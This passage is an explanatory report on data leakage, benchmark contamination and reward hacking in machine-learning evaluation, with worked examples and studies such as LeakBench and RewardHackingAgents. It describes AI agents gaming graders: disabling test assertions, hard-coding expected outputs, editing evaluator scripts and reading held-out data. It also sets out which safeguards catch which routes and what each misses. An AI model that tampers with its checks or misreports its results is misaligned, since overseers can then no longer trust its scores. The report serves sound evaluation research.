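# Data leakage, reward hacking and the testing of machine-learning systems

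## Training data, test data, reward and assurance: the basic ideas

Data leakage and reward hacking are two ways a machine-learning system can score well on a test without the skill the test should measure. Data leakage occurs when developers build or test a model using information that would not be available in real use. For instance, a fraud detector may look excellent because its builders gave it records that a bank creates only after finding the fraud. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when a system gets a high score in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose, as when a coding program switches off a test it cannot pass.

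Both failures matter because buyers, regulators and researchers rely on scores, above all those from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner wanted every evaluation to check whether agents were cheating, for example by hard-coding the outputs that a test expects. Another complained that it is hard to build a benchmark that a model has not already been trained on.

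### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, called the label. An X-ray might be labelled with a diagnosis, or a card payment with whether it was fraudulent. A training algorithm uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the model's answer is from the label. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to reduce the loss.

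A small loss on the training data does little to show that a model will perform well on new data. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains why with two students who prepare for an exam from past papers. Ellie memorises every answer. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% right. If the exam recycles old questions, Ellie scores 100%, but if the questions are new, Irene may still get 90% while Ellie cannot answer them. Recycled questions can therefore both raise a student's mark and rank the wrong student first.

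The textbook's distinction is between two quantities. For a model f, a loss l and n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ):

training error = (1/n) Σ l(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

generalisation error = E[l(y, f(x))]

The E stands for the average over the whole population of cases. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describes this as the expected loss on a random future example. Nobody can calculate this second quantity, because nobody has the whole population. Practitioners estimate it by keeping some of the data, called a held-out test set, out of training and computing the model's average loss on those examples. The estimate is sound because the model was fixed before it was tested on them. The model's error on the training examples is a biased estimate, usually too low, because those examples shaped the model. A sufficiently flexible model can fit even random labels perfectly,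 in which case its training error of zero is no guide to its error on new cases.

Two sets are rarely enough. Developers try many candidates, with different designs, inputs and settings, and must pick one. If they pick by test score, they partly pick the candidate that happened to suit those test examples, and the score no longer estimates performance on new ones. "If we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?" asks *Generalization*. Hence the usual division into three:

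- The training set fits the parameters.
- The validation set serves to compare candidates.
- The test set gives the final estimate, ideally once.

When data are scarce, K-fold cross-validation can replace a separate validation set. Developers split the training data into K parts and train K times, leaving out a different part each time. They measure the error on each left-out part and average the K results.

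In practice, collecting a fresh test set for every round of experiments is too expensive, so teams reuse old ones, and the line between validation and test data blurs. The book that contains *Generalization* says that the accuracies it reports are really validation accuracies, because it has no true test set. Public benchmarks give a whole field the same test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* sums up the rules as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." It also reports critics' worry that researchers who compete for years on the same questions end up fitting their models to the benchmark.

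One answer is to keep test data where model developers cannot access it. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation programme that does this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

Even when the test data are kept secret, testing still assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. A random split of a single hospital's records roughly satisfies this assumption, provided that the records do not overlap or depend on one another. However, the split does not make next year's patients, or another hospital's, resemble those in either half. When a system is used on cases from a different source or process, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) cases,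 the test score supports no conclusion about them without a further assumption about how the two sources are related.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of labels. The model produces an answer or an action, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer has a true objective, such as software that works, but training optimises a measurable substitute called the proxy reward, such as the share of ten automatic checks that the software passes. The two usually rise together, but when they diverge, training follows the proxy. A background page from NIST explains that developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that score highly.

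Modern language models learn in both ways, in stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text and other material from across the internet. Pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, then produces a base model that has learned the patterns in this material. Post-training refines the base model, partly by supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning.

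The reward in post-training can come from several kinds of grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for quality. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) describes, a function replaces the reward model and checks whether the output for a given question is correct. This works for mathematics and code, but only where such a check exists.

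*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even with an exact check, developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. For open-ended work, they increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model marks each answer on these criteria, and a formula combines the marks into one number. Rubrics extend the method to fields without a single right answer, but the result depends heavily on the model that does the marking.

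Finally, developers may turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser, a memory and a code runner, and letting it work through many steps towards a goal. Tools make the system more useful, but they also give it more ways to get a score. For example, an agent with a code runner can sometimes edit the file that contains the tests, which a model that only answers in text cannot do.

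### Two meanings of a data leak

In this report, "data leakage" means that information that should have been kept out gets into a model or its test. The phrase "data leak" can also refer to the opposite, information getting out. *What is data leakage in machine learning?* (Mucci, 2024) gives the example of a fraud-detection model trained on card payments, in a dataset with a column that records chargebacks. Customers usually start a chargeback after someone has detected the fraud, so the model learns that a chargeback nearly always means fraud. It does very well in validation but fails in service, because the column is still empty when the model has to make a decision. Contamination is the type of data leakage in which test questions, answers or hidden grading rules enter a language model's training data.

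In the second flow, training data come out of a finished model. A model may store particular examples, which is called memorisation, and someone with access to it may then get it to reproduce a private letter, or may work out that a certain patient's record was in the training set. (Security staff also speak of data leakage when a misconfigured server exposes stored files, but that needs no model at all.)

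An inward leak misleads whoever relies on the score, while an outward leak harms the people or firms whose data the model was trained on. Both can result from a model memorising its training text. The model may score too high on an exam whose questions it has memorised, and it may reproduce medical notes that were in the same text. Removing the exam questions from the training text fixes the score but does not stop the model from reproducing the notes.

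### Where leakage and reward hacking meet

The boundary between leakage and reward hacking is less clear for agents, because an agent can fetch the leaked information itself. Hamin and Edelman's post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators have implemented it. One kind is "solution contamination", in which the model accesses information that reveals the solution, for instance by finding a published walkthrough of a security puzzle online. The other is "grader gaming", in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance by disabling the assertions in a test.

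NIST argues that measurement should depend on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. Identifying either kind of failure therefore doesn't require judging what the model understood or meant. *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately combines the two failures. It asks agents to build machine-learning models and plants optional shortcuts in the tasks. An agent that exploits leaked test information as a shortcut both produces a model with a leakage problem and hacks its own reward.

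### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 programming tasks and the grader passes 900 of them, for a reported score of 90%. The evaluators discover that 200 of the tasks, with their solutions, were in the model's training data, and that the agent passed all 200. They exclude these tasks, read the records of the remaining passes, and find that the agent gamed the grader in 80 of them.

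| Count | Passes | Tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Without the leaked tasks | 700 | 800 | 87.5% |
| Without the gamed passes as well | 620 | 800 | 77.5% |

The drop from 90% to 77.5% means that the failure rate is 22.5% rather than 10%, so a manager who planned for one failure in every ten tasks will see more than two. Ordinary error bars would not have revealed this, because they cover only sampling error. If the 1,000 tasks are independent, the 95% interval around the reported score is roughly 88% to 92%, and the corrected figure is far below that range.

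A leaked task is removed from both the numerator and the denominator, because a pass on it doesn't show whether the agent could have managed without the leak. A gamed task stays in the denominator and counts as a failure, because the agent did not do the work. The 77.5% is therefore the share of the 80 clean tasks that the agent completed honestly. It might also have been able to complete some of the gamed tasks honestly, so its ability on the clean tasks could be anywhere from 77.5% to 87.5%.

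*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls the principle behind both corrections protocol validity: a score supports a claim about a capability only if success in the evaluation requires that capability. In 280 of the 900 passes, the capability was not required. Scores can also be too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that missing tools, conflicting prompts or rigid scoring rules can make a capable agent fail, in which case inspecting the records would raise the score.

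### From a score to assurance

A benchmark score measures how a system performed on certain tasks under certain rules. Assurance is about whether someone has good reason to rely on the system. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim here is a true-or-false statement about a defined property. It sets limits on the property's value and uncertainty, and specifies the period and conditions in which it applies. For example, "Over the next six months the agent will correctly complete at least three quarters of the routine repairs in this company's payroll software" is a claim about future use, while "The agent scored 90%" describes only a past result.

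The score may still serve as evidence for such a claim, along with inspections, simulations and audits. An argument must explain why this evidence bears on the claim. Together, the claim, argument and evidence form an assurance case, which is called a safety case when the claim is that a system is acceptably safe. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that no single technique is enough and that organisations need to combine several over a system's life.

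Accounts of assurance differ on how long the work lasts. The international standard leaves out vocabulary for services in continuous operation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, treats upkeep as essential, because updates can change a system and its surroundings can change even without updates. It calls for new checks at intervals or after particular events. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends a continuing process, covering both the technology and how people build it, over occasional inspections after a failure. Continuing assurance suits machine learning better, because the value of a test result depends so much on future cases resembling past ones. However, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge in early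 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance.

The agent's 900 passes support the claim about the payroll software only if the information was clean, the tasks were really done, and the result will hold on other data. The information was not clean for the 200 leaked tasks. In 80 of the remaining passes, the task was not really done, which the grader's verdict alone could not reveal. The 77.5% figure alone cannot show whether the result will hold on other data, because it describes 800 benchmark tasks, and a company's old and poorly documented code may be different. If the agent were well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it is right, staff would know which repairs to check. The agent's working records may also hold clues, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation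 of AI agents* argues, but a more direct check is to try the agent on the payroll code itself, using repairs whose correct outcome the company already knows and the agent has never seen.

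## How test information leaks into prediction models

Data leakage was a problem in prediction models well before language models existed. Such a model is usually built from a table with one row for each patient, payment or country and one column for each fact about it. The model learns to predict one column, the outcome, from the others, called features. The organisers of a modelling competition withhold the test rows, but in most scientific work the researcher has the whole table from the start, so test information can reach the model at almost any step.

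Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers from 17 fields had reported errors in their own field's machine-learning work. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. These are only the known cases, so they don't show what share of all papers have leaks. The count is probably low because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Even a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had a leak, which was found only after the paper had gathered more than 600 citations, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

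Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings. Four types involve poor separation between training and test data. One involves a feature the model should not have. The other three involve test cases that do not represent the population the claim is about.

### Poor separation between training and test data

The most basic error is to have no test set. A model scored on the same cases it was trained on can do well from memory alone, like a student who has already seen the exam questions.

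Test information can also leak during preprocessing, when researchers prepare a table before fitting a model. They fill in missing values (imputation), rescale columns and balance rare outcomes against common ones. Suppose a table of 1,000 card payments contains 20 frauds, and a researcher balances it by including each fraud 50 times. If the researcher then splits the rows at random, almost every fraud in the test set will have identical copies in the training set. The model can recognise these without learning anything about fraud. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the table first and copying only the frauds in the training set.

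The data can also contain duplicates from the start, for instance when two merged hospital archives include the same scan. The equivalent problem in language models is called contamination.

The last error of this kind is to choose features using all the data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard demonstration in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They take 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 features that are random noise. Since no feature is related to the class, any classifier's true error rate is 50%. They select the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 cases. Using only those features, they then cross-validate a classifier that gives each left-out case the class of its nearest neighbour. The average cross-validated error is about 3%.

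The false signal comes from chance correlations. With 50 cases, the correlation between a noise feature and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. The best 100 of 5,000 features are the top 2%, and chance alone gives them correlations of roughly 0.3 or more. For two equal classes, a correlation of 0.3 means that the class averages differ by 0.6 standard deviations. One such feature predicts the class poorly, but over 100 features the differences add up to 60 standard deviations, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of features, to about 10. The sum of the features therefore separates the classes by about six of its own standard deviations.

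Cross-validation cannot detect this, because the left-out cases were already used to choose the features. On new cases the correlations vanish and the error is 50%. The correct procedure repeats the selection in every fold, using only that fold's training cases, and gives an estimate near 50%.

Statistics courses often use this example. Slides from the University of Michigan start with the same 50 samples and 5,000 predictors. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* presents it as a cancer study with 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements, in which the analyst first picks the 20 most significant genes. Similarly, in *A Case Study*, a researcher picks the 300 predictors that best separate two groups, plots the same samples using only those predictors, and takes the near-perfect separation as proof that they work. However, predictors selected from noise would produce much the same plot.

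### Features that stand in for the answer

Even a perfect split does not prevent leakage if one of the columns gives away the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Undiagnosed patients would not be taking these drugs, and the prediction is trivial for patients who already are. The chargeback column in the earlier fraud example has the same problem.

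This category has no subtypes, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task. The length of a hospital stay is a reasonable input for a model that checks bills after discharge, but it is a leak in a model used at admission to estimate a patient's risk of death. No general-purpose program can distinguish these uses by examining the numbers in the column. Someone has to know when the hospital records the value and when it needs the prediction.

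### Test cases that do not match the claim

Test information commonly leaks when a model trains on data from after the period it is tested on. If a table has one row per country per year, ordinary cross-validation shuffles the rows, so a model may train on a country's rows for 1989 and 1991 and be tested on 1990. If the country was at war in both 1989 and 1991, war in 1990 is easy to predict, but a forecaster working in 1989 would not have the 1991 row.

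A similar problem occurs when rows in the training set are related to rows in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, although images of the same patients were in both sets. The same can happen in studies of protein function when proteins from one family are in both sets.

The best-known example is *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The first version of the paper split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, and another researcher publicly asked whether the network could be memorising patients' anatomy. If a patient has four images and one lands in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set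 is 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. A network could then recognise a patient's ribcage and reproduce a diagnosis from the training set.

The corrected version, of December 2017, divided the data by patient:

| Set | Patients | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 28,744 | 98,637 |
| Validation | 1,672 | 6,351 |
| Test | 389 | 420 |

The main claim still held on this clean split. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of true cases found. The network scored 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the advantage may be very small. A leak makes a result untrustworthy without proving it wrong, and only a new analysis can show whether the result holds.

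The last type, sampling bias, is the most debatable. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so tested its model on an easier population than the one it made claims about. Other researchers found that pneumonia models trained on one hospital's images did poorly on another's. No test information reaches the model in either case, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. They include it because it too produces misleading correlations and inflated scores. The hospital example is better treated as out-of-distribution data, since the remedy is to test on data from the new hospital.

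### What leaks did to research on civil war

To see whether leakage changes conclusions as well as scores, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war. They found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, and these were the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

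Three of the papers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

The paper by Muchlinski and colleagues had the most striking leak. More than 95% of the values in its test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no test values. The researchers filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a program that took the outcome, war or peace, as one of its inputs. The program therefore gave test rows values typical of war or of peace, depending on the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

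The leak also favoured random forests, which combine many decision trees, over logistic regression. According to the preprint of the reanalysis, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the filled-in values clustered in narrow ranges. A random forest can learn that a value within a certain range means peace, whereas logistic regression can only learn whether higher values make war more or less likely.

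Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, reused the filled-in training data from that paper and inherited its error. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake. Their features included other research teams' codes for the start of the same wars, and the duration of the war, which has a value only if there was one. The preprint gives the corrected results:

| Study | Measure | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Best simple method, corrected |
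|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.975 |

The simple method is logistic regression in the first three rows and, in the last, a rule that predicts whatever happened in the previous year. Even a small leak can overturn a conclusion that rests on a small difference. Kaufman and colleagues had compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Correcting the leak lowered the models' accuracy by less than two percentage points, but that was enough to remove any advantage over repeating the previous year's outcome.

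The corrected figures should not be taken as good estimates of how predictable civil war is. Kapoor and Narayanan kept the original test sets for comparison, and they do not recommend testing on data with 95% of the values missing. The reanalysis does, however, remove the evidence that the complex models were better.

### AUROC and AUPRC

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, an analyst lowers the score at which the model raises an alarm, step by step. At each step, the analyst plots the share of true cases flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of other cases flagged by mistake (the false positive rate). The area under the curve equals the probability given above:

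AUROC = P(score of a random positive case > score of a random negative case), counting ties as half

AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is another name for the true positive rate.

AUPRC = ∫ precision(r) dr, for recall r from 0 to 1

Random guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its AUPRC is about equal to the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. AUPRC values from datasets with different prevalence are therefore not comparable. For example, an AUPRC of 0.27 is poor if half the patients die but quite good if 2% do.

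The two measures can react very differently to a leak when the outcome is rare. Take 10,000 hospital admissions with 200 deaths. At some threshold, a model flags 100 of the patients who die and 490 of the 9,800 who survive. Now add a leaking feature that cuts the false alarms to 98:

| | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the leak | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| With the leak | 1% | 50% | 51% |

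Precision triples, but the point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve moves by only four percentage points, so a reader who sees only the area under the curve (AUROC) may notice nothing unusual.

### Automated modelling brings the leaks back

Careful statisticians know to leave out a column such as length of stay. An automated agent that chooses its own features may not, and Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, set out to measure how often this happens. In every task, the model must predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The study uses three datasets:

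- A synthetic set of admissions to several hospitals, in which the researchers know exactly which features leak. About 8% of the patients die.
- MIMIC-IV, real records of 430,731 admissions to a single US centre, with 2.0% mortality.
- Real records from 14 Chinese hospitals, covering 1.94 million admissions. The main analysis uses 12 of the hospitals and 1.79 million admissions, with 0.52% mortality.

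Each task has a prediction time, which is admission for the synthetic and Chinese data and 24 hours after admission for MIMIC-IV. A feature is valid only if its value exists by then. Length of stay is not valid, nor are procedures and diagnoses that arise during the stay. A feature calculated from several columns is valid only if all of its source columns are, and a feature without a declared source counts as invalid.

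On the synthetic data, a naive pipeline that used every column had an apparent AUPRC of 0.45, which fell to 0.27 when the researchers removed the leaking features and refitted it. They had tuned the synthetic leaks to match an earlier mortality study in which AUPRC rose from 0.242 to 0.444, so the size of this gap is partly a result of their design. The real data are better evidence. On MIMIC-IV, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. On the Chinese data, removing the leaks from the model built by a code-writing agent lowered its AUPRC from 0.28 to 0.14.

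Leaks of this kind can occur without a language model. A simple program that kept adding whichever feature most improved the validation score chose every leaking feature in all ten runs. Changing its target from AUROC to AUPRC made no difference, because a leaking feature improves both. The leaks occur because the objective rewards prediction regardless of when the information becomes available.

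A sentence in the instructions greatly changed how often language-model agents used leaking features. In September 2026, Bao and colleagues tested two then-current models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the instructions asked for the highest AUROC and did not mention a prediction time, each model used leaking features in all 10 runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission and use no later information, neither used them in any of its 10 runs. With only ten runs, the 95% interval for a result of zero extends to 31%.

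In August, an older DeepSeek model leaked in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10 despite the same explicit rule, although the full records of those runs no longer exist. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak under either set of instructions. It confirmed that the late features raised the AUROC, then excluded them because they would not be available at admission. Claude was tested in a chat interface with only three runs per condition, so the results show that a model can avoid the leak without being told to, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often.

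### Why provenance works where names fail

An obvious defence is a list of forbidden column names. In LeakBench, such a list caught the leaks in all 10 runs when the columns had their original names. The researchers then relabelled the columns, for example by calling length of stay "severity_index", and the list caught none. The feature-selecting program still chose the same columns, because renaming a column does not change its values or how well they predict death.

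A check based on provenance, the record of where each value came from and when, caught the leaks in 10 of 10 runs under every naming scheme. It also caught leaks that the researchers had combined into a new feature called "composite_risk". The check treated the whole feature as invalid if its declared sources included a late column, and rejected it by default if it had no declared sources. A program could then repair the leak without a language model by dropping the flagged features and refitting the model.

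The check depends on accurate records of each feature's sources. When the researchers declared false sources for a leaking feature, the feature passed. The check also does not examine preprocessing inside the agent's own code, so it would miss the leak if an agent rescaled a column using the whole cohort. Independent clinicians have not yet confirmed the availability labels for the two real datasets.

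### When the agent can also change the score

In LeakBench, agents choose features but cannot reach the scoring program. Many engineering agents instead work in a single folder that contains the training code, test data and evaluation script. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) separates two ways to cheat in such a folder: tampering with the evaluator, a form of grader gaming, and reading held-out data during training.

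The benchmark has three tasks: credit risk, image classification and the sentiment of film reviews. Its software logs every change to a file and every attempt to read the test data. The researchers compared four settings using scripted attacks, with 120 runs per setting for each of two language models:

| Setting | Tampering with the evaluator | Reading held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Succeeds | Succeeds |
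| Score computed by a clean external copy of the evaluator | Blocked | Succeeds |
| No access to test files during training | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Both defences | Blocked | Blocked |

The results were the same in every run, so neither defence can replace the other. The researchers also ran agents without an attack script, telling them only to improve the metric. These agents changed the evaluation in half of the runs but never read the held-out data. The external evaluator kept all of the tampering from affecting the score.

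The 50% figure is weak evidence about how often current agents tamper, because it pools two agent designs and both language models were small and already old, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The finding about the defences is more likely to hold for newer models, because it depends on what the software permits and not on which model is running. However, the file log can miss a read that the agent makes through a separate process.

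With these agents, scoring by an external copy raised the median running time by about 25–31%, partly because of the extra trusted calculations. Blocking access to the test files added only a few per cent. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, using both defences added about 2% and produced no false positives.

### What each safeguard catches

Each of the usual safeguards closes a particular route and leaves others open.

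| Safeguard | Catches | Does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting all preprocessing inside each fold | Imputation, rescaling, balancing or feature selection that uses test cases | Duplicates, shared patients, features recorded too late |
| Splitting by group | The same patient, family or site on both sides | Links between rows that nobody has recorded |
| Splitting by time | Training on records from after the test period | Features filled in after the prediction time |
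| Availability labels | Late features, including those hidden in combined features | False labels, overlapping rows, faulty preprocessing |
| Blocking access to test files | An agent that reads the test data during training | Late features in the training data, a changed evaluator |
| Scoring with a trusted evaluator | False reported scores | Every leak that reaches the model itself |

A model tested on a split by time can still use features recorded after the point of prediction. For example, a hospital model can train on records from 2024, be tested on records from 2025, and still rely on length of stay, which nobody knows at admission. Labeling each feature with the time it becomes available solves that problem, but it does not keep the same patient from appearing in both years. That requires a split by group, in this case by patient.

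The civil-war data show why one correction may not be enough. After Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the imputation in Wang's study, the best complex model had an AUROC of 0.82 under shuffled cross-validation. When they trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, it fell to 0.77. The best logistic regression fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, which turned a near tie into a small lead for the older method. Some of the complex model's fall may reflect real change in the world after 1988 rather than the removal of a leak, and a split by time cannot separate the two.

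Even preprocessing done separately inside each fold can overstate a model's performance. Suppose a clinic's model will receive patients one at a time, but the researcher fills in missing values in the test set using all the test patients together. Each prediction then draws on patients who would not yet have arrived, even though no training data is involved. The test has to present cases in the order and form in which the model will receive them in use.

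Because detecting leakage depends so much on knowing the task, Kapoor and Narayanan also propose a "model info sheet". Its 21 questions require researchers to argue that the training and test data are properly separated, that every feature is legitimate and that the test cases match the paper's claim. The sheet would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers, none of which could be detected by reading the papers alone. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a cancer-biomarker review from November 2025, recommends similar checks because it still finds results inflated by premature feature selection and data from future timepoints. However, a sheet contains only what its author knows and chooses to write, and reviewers cannot verify the answers without the code and data.

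## Test questions in the training data of language models

Developers pre-train language models on text from across the internet, which also holds most published benchmarks. Contamination is therefore hard to prevent, whereas a researcher with a table of patients can look at every row and decide where to split the data. Outsiders can rarely examine a language model's training data, so contamination is also hard for them to prove.

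### How test questions get in

The simplest way for test questions to enter a language model's training data is through the web. Someone uploads a benchmark's question file to a code-hosting site or discusses the questions on a forum, and the model developers' crawler collects the page. Benchmark creators can keep the test private or add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter out pages containing it, but many older benchmarks have been public for years.

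Training data can also contain a test question in different words. *BAITBENCH* cites earlier research in which paraphrased test items passed filters that search for matching text, and Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, makes the same point about translations. A Chinese version of an English arithmetic problem shares almost no text with the original but has the same answer.

Synthetic data can also bring test material into a training set. Developers often have one language model write training examples for another. If the first model has memorised a benchmark, or if someone gave it benchmark questions as a starting point, its examples can contain test material that does not match any line of the original benchmark.

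In post-training, the tasks themselves may be very close to the benchmark. The developers of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 models checked their data against 30 benchmarks, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the instructions for a language-model judge that compares one training problem with one benchmark question. The judge looks for two things:

- Answer leakage means that solving the training problem also yields the benchmark's answer. For example, a model trained on a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² has the answer to a question about the first 50.
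- Method leakage means that the same method solves both, and only surface details or numbers differ, as when the training problem asks about the first 60 odd numbers.

Method leakage is not clearly a fault, since the purpose of training is to learn methods from examples. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates "benchleaking", in which a benchmark's test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which developers aim at a benchmark without using its test examples, for instance by writing similar questions or tuning the model to the expected answer format. Either can produce a score that overstates the model's skill elsewhere, but only benchleaking is contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines a separate problem, which is that agents with a browser can find the questions online during the test.

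### Searching the training data for matches

Developers who have the training data can search it for test questions. They usually look for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), that the data shares with the test. *Tmax* (2026), which describes a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, gives a typical procedure. A program checks every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each training task and flags the task if any of these runs also occurs in a benchmark task.

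The Tmax dataset had no overlap with either of two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks. Only one of the other datasets in the comparison had measurable overlap, at 0.2% and 0.5% of its tasks. The length of the text window used to check for overlap is a compromise, because short windows match stock phrases that thousands of unrelated tasks share, while long ones miss questions that have been slightly edited.

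These low figures rule out little beyond copied task descriptions, because the program compared only descriptions. It would have missed paraphrases, translations, and any training task that included a benchmark's solution under a new description. A language-model judge like Nvidia's can detect some paraphrases and translations, but it compares one pair at a time. Comparing a million training examples with 5,000 test questions would take five billion judgements, so developers need a faster search to choose which pairs to judge. Both methods also require the training data, which outside auditors of a commercial model do not have.

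### Testing whether the text is too familiar

An auditor without the training data may still have access to the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the text the model is trained on, so the simplest test is to measure the model's average loss on the benchmark questions and treat an unusually low loss as a sign of exposure.

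Min-K%, a refinement of this idea, uses only the least likely tokens. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model gives a very low probability, such as an odd name or an arbitrary number. Memorised text contains fewer of them. For a text x:

Min-K%(x) = average of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability

For a question of ten tokens, with K set to 20, the score is about −3.9 if the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. If the model has memorised the question and gives them 0.3 and 0.5, the score rises to about −0.9.

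The difficulty is that easy text also gets a high score. A question full of common phrases may contain no unlikely tokens even if the model was never trained on it. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, compared several methods on 11 base models whose training data are public. They measured the AUROC, here the probability that a dataset from the training data scores higher than one from outside it:

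| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average probability of the text | 0.585 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least likely tokens | 0.599 |
| zlib | Loss, adjusted for how far the text can be compressed | 0.759 |
| CoDeC | Change in probability when similar text comes first | 0.961 |

Min-K% was only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adjusting for how predictable the text is helps a great deal, and CoDeC does this by comparing the model with itself. All four methods need token probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly withhold. The same kind of score can also be used in a privacy attack to infer whether a person's record was in the training data.

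### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues found a way to use a model's probabilities to detect training on test questions while limiting false alarms. Most benchmark files list their questions in a fixed but arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders, whereas a model that did may assign question 13 a higher probability when it comes right after question 12.

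The auditor joins the questions in their published order and calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. The auditor then shuffles the questions many times, repeats the calculation, and counts how often a shuffled order does at least as well:

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as likely as the published one) / (1 + number of shuffled orders)

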